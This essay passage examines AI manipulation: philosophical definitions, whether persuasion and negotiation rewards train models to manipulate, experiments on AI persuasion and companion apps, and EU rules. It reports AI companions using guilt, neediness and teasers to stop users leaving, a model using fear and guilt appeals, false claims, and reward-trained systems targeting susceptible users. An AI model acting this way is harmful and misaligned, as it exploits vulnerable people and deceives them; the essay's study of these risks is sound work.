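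In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it, even though the manipulator has done nothing differently. This definition puts too much responsibility on the victim and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. A debt-collection company could exploit it by putting "our agent may use emotional tactics" at the top of every message. If the notice really made debtors aware of the tactics, the messages would no longer count as manipulation under this definition, however angry the messages were.

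### Indifference to reasons

Klenk instead proposes that a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk first called this influence "careless" but now uses "indifference" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "careless" suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers.

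Whether persuasion is manipulative depends on how the persuader chooses the method. Suppose two doctors give a smoker the same frightening warning, in the same words. The doctor who chose it because it shows the smoker the danger is not manipulating him, but the one who would have used any fright that worked is. The seller, the debt agent and the companion all choose their words for the effect, so all three are manipulative on this account.

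| | Bypasses reason, taken literally | Faulty belief, desire or emotion | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | No | No | No | No |
| Acorn seller | No | Yes | Only if the customer can't tell how the pitch works, for instance if the seller secretly tracks their mood | Yes |
| Debt agent | No | Only if the fear or guilt is out of proportion | Yes, if the debtor takes the anger for a real reaction | Yes |
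| Companion | No | Only if the user comes to believe or want something without good reason | Yes | Yes |

The doctor is not manipulative under any account in the table, so causing a strong emotion is not enough to make influence manipulative. The companion is the most disputed case because its words may be kind, true and suited to the user's sadness, which leaves its purpose as the only possible objection.

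Calling something manipulative also doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Under Klenk's account, many parents of young children are manipulative, but Klenk suspects that their manipulation is often permissible. Most philosophers think that good consequences can sometimes justify manipulation, for instance when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But few think manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target. Many object that it undermines people's control over their own decisions, or treats them as devices to operate. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". On this view, the companion may wrong a user even if the conversation makes them feel better.

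### Manipulation without a human manipulator

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it to be hidden. For the companion, there may be no such person. Its developers might have rewarded it for longer conversations, expecting it to become more interesting, and training might have made it more consoling instead because consolation prolonged conversations more. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that accounts based on trickery don't easily cover influence that emerges this way, although it may be a greater threat than deliberate misuse.

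One solution, suggested in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), is to attribute to a system the intentions of its designers or users, or the purpose of the product. The paper also suggests asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. A company that rewards its model for long conversations with lonely people could reasonably be expected to foresee that some of them would talk for too long.

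Carroll and colleagues instead define intent without requiring a human-like mind. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition separates systematic patterns from accidents, and researchers could test for intent by changing the circumstances. If they stopped the companion from consoling people and it began to end every message with a cliffhanger, that would suggest its behaviour was organised around keeping users talking. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible whether or not the system intends the behaviour.

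Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of intent, incentive, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Harm is the hardest feature to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a lonely user would have rung a friend, an AI companion may have done harm, but if the user would have sat alone, it may have helped. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they want to spend with a system and asking them later whether they approve of how it has changed them.

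Definitions of deception by AI have moved in the same direction. According to *AI Deception* (2023), a system is deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, whether or not it aims to cause them. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also defines deception by its effects, specifically whether false beliefs lead people to act in the system's favour. If a seller model regularly makes false claims that its acorns have a distinguished ancestry and gets higher prices as a result, it is deceptive by both definitions.

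### Do these rewards favour manipulation?

The argument that they do has three premises:

1. The reward depends on how far the counterpart moves, and not on whether they have good reasons to move.
2. Emotional skill gives a model more ways to move them.
3. Training strengthens whatever moves them, so it will strengthen manipulation wherever manipulation works.

Premise 1 is true of the simplest rewards for price, repayment or a change of opinion. These rewards nearly match Klenk's definition of manipulation, because nothing in them depends on the counterpart's reasons. But they don't necessarily teach dishonesty. A seller trained on price might learn that quoting the true market value works best. On Klenk's account, even that could be manipulative if the seller would have said it whether or not it informed the customer. That is a harsh judgment of an honest statement, and most customers would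 worry more about training that taught the seller to be dishonest.

The premise is less true of rewards with several parts. Fliggy's hotel negotiator also had to follow rules about prices and forbidden words, and the judge in EmoDistill gave credit for good use of the facts. Rewards for a user's mood raise a different concern, because they give the system an incentive to change that mood. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal to identify a person's "delicate state", meaning the beliefs, moods and other things that a system should have no incentive to change.

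Premise 1 is false for the tree reward alone, because no counterpart is involved and the reward gives the model no incentive to influence anyone. A developer might, for example, use it to train a model that sorts survey answers by emotion. The danger comes from combining the tree reward with a goal of persuasion, and the two uses Zhao and colleagues suggest are persuasion and negotiation. If a developer added a reward for price, and the first three assumptions were true, the tree reward would improve the model's emotional skill and the price reward would train the model to use that skill on the customer.

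Some invented figures show how premise 2 could work. Suppose an honest pitch wins over 35% of customers. A pitch that makes people feel guilty wins over 60% of anxious customers but only 20% of the others, and one customer in ten is anxious. A seller who can't tell them apart should be honest with everyone, because guilt would win over only 24% overall:

$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.20 = 0.24$$

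A seller who can recognise the anxious customers can use guilt on them and honesty on the rest:

$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.35 = 0.375$$

Better emotion reading has made manipulation profitable for a seller who previously had no use for it, and it harms the most vulnerable customers. Williams and Carroll found a similar pattern in simulations, where models learned to target the few susceptible users. Susser and colleagues likewise expect manipulation to be more effective the more closely it targets a particular person's weaknesses.

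But emotional skill also gives a model more honest ways to persuade people. A seller who notices that a customer is confused can explain the guarantee again. Among human negotiators, those who read or understood emotions well tended to find better deals for both sides or leave the other side more satisfied. Some manipulation takes very little skill. In the EmoDistill experiments, choosing emotions at random was enough to make a large model much better at collecting debts.

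Premise 3 needs its qualification, "wherever manipulation works". If guilt persuaded only 30% of anxious customers, the same training would favour honesty with everyone. Cheng and You's persuaders, for example, relied mostly on evidence and credibility, although their reward didn't require it. Carroll and colleagues also note that a system may never act on an incentive, because it has too little data or training, or finds another strategy that works well enough.

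A delayed reward, like the one suggested earlier for sales, can reduce a model's incentive to manipulate people, but the longer period also gives the model more time to do so. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender system, which chooses what to show people online, can't get a user addicted in one step but might over many. They also mention that social media companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait. This fits the idea that the companies' systems had learned to promote whatever provoked a reaction, though the way people share posts probably contributed.

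A developer therefore can't rule out manipulation by pointing to good intentions or satisfied customers, although some rewards for influencing people may not lead to it. Before combining such a reward with emotional training, the developer should at least check whether the model treats anxious, lonely or confused counterparts differently from others, and whether that difference grows after the training.

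### What else emotional skill is good for

A model that avoided emotion altogether would not be a safe alternative. Klenk points out that emotions can be responses to good reasons even when people haven't thought those reasons through. Someone who feels uneasy about a contract may have noticed something wrong with it, and a good adviser would ask about the unease before explaining the terms again. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to influence others. The opposite vice is failing to influence people when one should, such as by letting a drunk friend drive home. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because people constantly use small amounts of it to put each other at ease. Cohen defines manipulation unusually broadly, but a counsellor who calms a frightened client before discussing the problem is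 doing something valuable.

Emotional skill can also protect people from manipulation. An agent acting for the debtor could recognise the collector's anger as a tactic and pass on only the offer, "$50 a month for two years". This might work better than a warning, because people can recognise a tactic and still be affected by it. Klenk gives the example of a woman in online marketing who knows exactly why she sees advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty, yet begins to doubt her decision not to have children. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests the warning approach, with an interface that tells users about a chatbot's manipulative tactics.

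A developer could train the debtor's agent to recognise pressure in messages that people have labelled, without rewarding it for swaying anyone. But the creditor could train a collection agent to write messages that get past such agents, and creditors can usually afford better models than people in debt.

In their broader impacts statement, Zhao and colleagues write that emotion recognition may lead to more constructive interactions that serve users, and to new uses such as counselling and therapy. They also warn of harm from misaligned models, whether the misalignment is deliberate or accidental. In the 2025 preprint, they support this warning with the acorn experiment, writing that the ability to recognise emotions is "directly correlated" with the ability to persuade and manipulate other agents. They caution that their experiments don't account for cultural differences in how people express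 and recognise emotion. This matters for counselling, since a model that misreads a client's distress may do harm even when it is meant to help.

The statement warns about misaligned models harming their users and does not discuss the proposed reward. In a negotiation, the person at risk is usually the other party, and the model doesn't have to be misaligned to harm them. A debt-collection agent that frightens people into paying with their rent money may be doing what the creditor wants.

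## How far AI persuasion moves people, and what rules limit it

The harm a debt-collection agent or a seller could do depends on how much a language model can influence real people, and on whether emotional skill helps. Several large experiments offer evidence on both questions. People often change their minds after a conversation with a model that openly argues a case, but their views hardly shift when a chatbot slips the same case into conversations about other things. Facts have mostly changed people's opinions more than appeals to feelings have, but they haven't had the same advantage in changing what people do.

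### Models against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people of proven persuasive skill. Participants in the UK rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten policy proposals. They then had a text conversation with a human or a model, typically lasting 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

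The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to use and were paid for about eight hours of research. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

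| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI with human-length messages at human speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

No human persuader in the main experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. But when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

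The comparison covers only text, which suits a language model better than a canvasser who normally talks to people in person. It also involved strangers and political opinions. No participants haggled over a price, so the result provides little direct evidence about negotiation.

### Facts or feelings

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. Without limits, the models replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Holding a model to the debaters' pace and length cut the number of checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12 and eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

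Warmth may have contributed too. The slower model's partners also felt less understood, by about 7 points out of 100, though their ratings of its arguments fell further, by 12 points. But human persuaders were no more persuasive in the 71% of their conversations where they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts.

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested such strategies directly by having 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people. In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions. Telling it to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

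Two of the strategies depend on understanding the other person. In moral reframing, the persuader makes the case in terms of the listener's values, and in deep canvassing, the persuader gets the listener to talk about their experiences before arguing. Both did significantly worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

These results count against assumption 3, at least for political opinions, but they don't refute it. A model with a better understanding of emotion might listen or reframe more skilfully than the 2025 models did when instructed to.

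Tailoring the message to the listener also added little. Giving the models information such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion increased the effect by only 0.43 points on average. Argyle et al. (2025) likewise found that neither tailored messages nor interaction with an AI persuaded people much more than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Neither study gave a model moment-to-moment information about the listener's mood, which emotional skill would provide.

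### What training for persuasion added

The *Levers* study also trained models to persuade, using changes in real people's opinions, so it is a useful test of the outcome rewards that other developers have tried only on simulated listeners. It compared two methods on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

The first method, imitating about 9,000 successful conversations, made no clear difference to persuasion (0.26 points). For the second, the team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuader then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points and made the small Llama about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so effective persuasion doesn't require a company's largest model.

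The gain came with a small drop, of 2.2 percentage points, in the share of claims that were accurate. Asking for facts could lower accuracy more. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by a later version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not what made the models persuasive. When the team told the large Llama to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

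Hackenburg and colleagues link the gain from the reward model to information, because the chosen replies also contained more claims. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the gain. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion, so the added claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The rest could have come from clearer writing, better timing or a more suitable tone. Researchers could test whether emotional skill was involved by having people rate how well the chosen and rejected replies responded to the listener's feelings.

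### Signing, giving and investing

People who change their minds don't necessarily act on it. To measure action, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, after talking to a model (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

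Across eight strategies, the effect on people's opinions was only weakly correlated with the effect on whether they signed (0.18, not significant). Presenting facts and evidence changed opinions most but increased signatures least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the other strategies increased signatures most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) and leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6).

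One of the eight strategies used vivid images and descriptions of injustice to arouse empathy and moral outrage. It increased signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, a substantial but not exceptional effect. Emotional appeals can therefore get people to act, but so can several methods that need little emotional insight. The effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the models mostly prompted them to act on existing views.

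Donations showed a larger difference between models and people. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity increased the average gift by 7p, compared with a neutral chat. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve, increased it by 21p. Participants rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they also rated it higher on every other quality, so we can't tell from the ratings whether empathy caused the larger increase. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

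### Fear, guilt and faulty arguments

Google DeepMind tested manipulative appeals more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to prefer a risky fund. In one version, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they didn't specify any tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group of people read one-sided information cards instead.

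In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% when it didn't. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups. The model changed more opinions than the cards did with or without these instructions, and the study found no significant difference between the two conditions.

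The instructions mattered more on the other topics, where they made the model better at strengthening the investment choices people already leaned towards and at reversing preferences about supplements. The model had less influence on what people did with their money than on their opinions. People who had talked to it were more willing to put real bonus money into their investment strategy, but the conversations had no clear effect on donations to a political cause or on giving up part of the bonus for a supplement trial, which was the closest of the three to a purchase.

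Emotional language may weaken readers' scrutiny more than it persuades them. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had models add emotion to arguments with faulty logic. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. A model added a line about the joy of watching them dart around the room. With such additions, readers were 14.5% worse at identifying the type of fallacy, on a standard measure of accuracy, but found the arguments only slightly more convincing.

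The models also often missed the emotion they were aiming for. They made arguments more emotional in 94% of cases, but in 74% human judges saw a different emotion from the intended one. Readers who felt fear, sadness or enjoyment found the arguments more convincing than readers who felt no particular emotion, so a model that was better at evoking a chosen emotion might persuade more people. This is one of the few places in these experiments where a weak grasp of emotion plausibly limited the models' persuasiveness. Evoking a chosen emotion is also a way to get people to accept bad arguments.

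There is some evidence that people notice and value emotional material. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that participants in debates with a model rated personal stories as the model's most persuasive strategy. But a model has no personal life, so its personal stories are normally invented.

### Companions that don't want users to leave

Some companion apps use emotion to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o chat with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Five of the apps replied manipulatively to 37% of the goodbyes on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

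The researchers measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges (the neutral reply was slightly different) and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

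| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

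All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. A simple teaser that aroused curiosity worked best, while the needy reply worked least well and put many people off. People stayed because they were curious, or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Among those who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

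De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. But the results suggest that a companion rewarded for longer conversations wouldn't need much emotional understanding. It could learn to end every evening with a teaser, and a developer who watched for complaints might never notice, because the teaser did not make people more likely to want to quit.

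### When nobody has asked to be persuaded

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Models are good at getting people to accept a message. Leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026).

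In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, such as when discussing jobs. At the end, some of the people who had used an ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

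The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these shifts would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point figure is compatible with no effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to talk about basic income, which came up in two or three conversations per person, on average, over the eight weeks. It never came up for 40% of the covert group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

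The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In the *Levers* study, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the open conversation would still have about four times the effect of the covert arguments.

This is reassuring about general-purpose chatbots that secretly promote a policy, but less so about sellers, debt collectors and companions, because they can raise their subject themselves. When a debt collector messages a debtor, the conversation is already about the debt, and the debtor may not feel free to leave it.

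### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted guidelines on them two days later, which Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes are not binding.

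Emotional appeals are not illegal in themselves. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines treat persuasion that "appeals to reason and emotions" as lawful if it explains the system's objectives and how it works. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative". But PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* says companies that predict people's emotional responses to make advertising more persuasive need to check carefully that it isn't manipulative. A negotiator trained to read emotions would also raise the question of whether its influence is manipulative.

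The prohibition applies even if no one intended the manipulation, as both DLA Piper and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* point out, because it covers techniques with the "effect" of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. A developer therefore couldn't escape it by explaining that the model had learned the technique during training. This addresses much of the difficulty philosophers have with manipulation that has no human manipulator.

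The requirement of significant harm is a much bigger limit. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and that its severity, scale, duration and cumulative effects matter, as does the vulnerability of the people affected. A customer who overpays by $49 for an acorn has probably not suffered significant harm, although a seller that did this to a million people would be a harder case. A collection agent that frightens a poor tenant into handing over rent money is much closer to what the Act prohibits. A companion that delays one goodbye by 80 seconds is probably not prohibited, but one that encourages months of dependence might be.

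These prohibitions cover the systems that companies sell or use, and none is aimed at a reward for larger emotion trees. A developer could train a model with such a reward and would have to worry about Article 5 only because of what the resulting product did to people.

### Consumer and companion laws

Consumer law covers many of the smaller harms. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken, even if the harm is not significant. Inventing a distinguished ancestry for an acorn would be a clear example of a misleading practice. If a company's practice foreseeably affects a particularly vulnerable group, the test is how an average member of that group would react. This matters for a seller that uses guilt only on anxious customers.

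The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including telling consumers that the seller's job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. A model that learned to plead for its job would therefore break EU law, whether or not the plea worked. DLA Piper notes that the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act also use consumer law to interpret what it means to distort behaviour.

In the US, New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both contain rules about telling users they are talking to software and require companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. As passed, neither prohibits a companion from pleading with an adult who is trying to leave.

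### Company frameworks

Leading AI companies also publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would address persuasion through other policies. By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, which remains in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

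A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to argue in writing that the remaining risk was acceptable. Google can consider whether other companies' models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, so the standard depends partly on competitors. Google describes the threshold as exploratory.

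This framework addresses large-scale misuse, so a sales agent that reads emotions well and overcharges people would probably fall far below its threshold. The law matters more than the frameworks for ordinary commercial manipulation.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Disclosure is the most common proposal, but telling people that they are dealing with AI doesn't seem to protect them much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Labels may even make people easier to persuade. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they believed it came from AI. Disclosing the purpose of a conversation is perhaps more useful, since it lets people decide whether to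 have the conversation at all. But it didn't stop people from being persuaded in the study by Velez and colleagues, where the openly argumentative chatbot had by far the larger effect.

Requiring accuracy would prevent one kind of harm without making models much less persuasive. In the *Levers* study, training models to imitate successful conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by 4.9 percentage points and left them just as persuasive. Customers can't be expected to catch false claims themselves, because in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). Accuracy rules would not stop a model from choosing true statements in order to frighten someone.

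Limiting the length and speed of the model's replies had a larger effect, reducing the shift in opinion by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%. The limit was meant to explain the AI's advantage, not to protect anyone, but a regulator could require something similar of automated sellers and debt collectors. They would still be as persuasive as champion debaters, and they would be less useful to people who wanted a full answer.

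Manipulation tests can find tactics that a developer might otherwise miss. Akbulut and colleagues used a second model to look for eight tactics in Gemini's messages, after comparing that model's judgments with people's. A developer could use such a test to reduce appeals to guilt and fear, and Flourish's record suggests that a companion can do without manipulative farewells. But the number of tactics did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds, so a model with a low count may still have a lot of influence. The results also differed between topics and countries, and participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and US on most measures. A developer who trained a model to read emotions in negotiations would therefore have to test it with the kinds of people and negotiations it would encounter.
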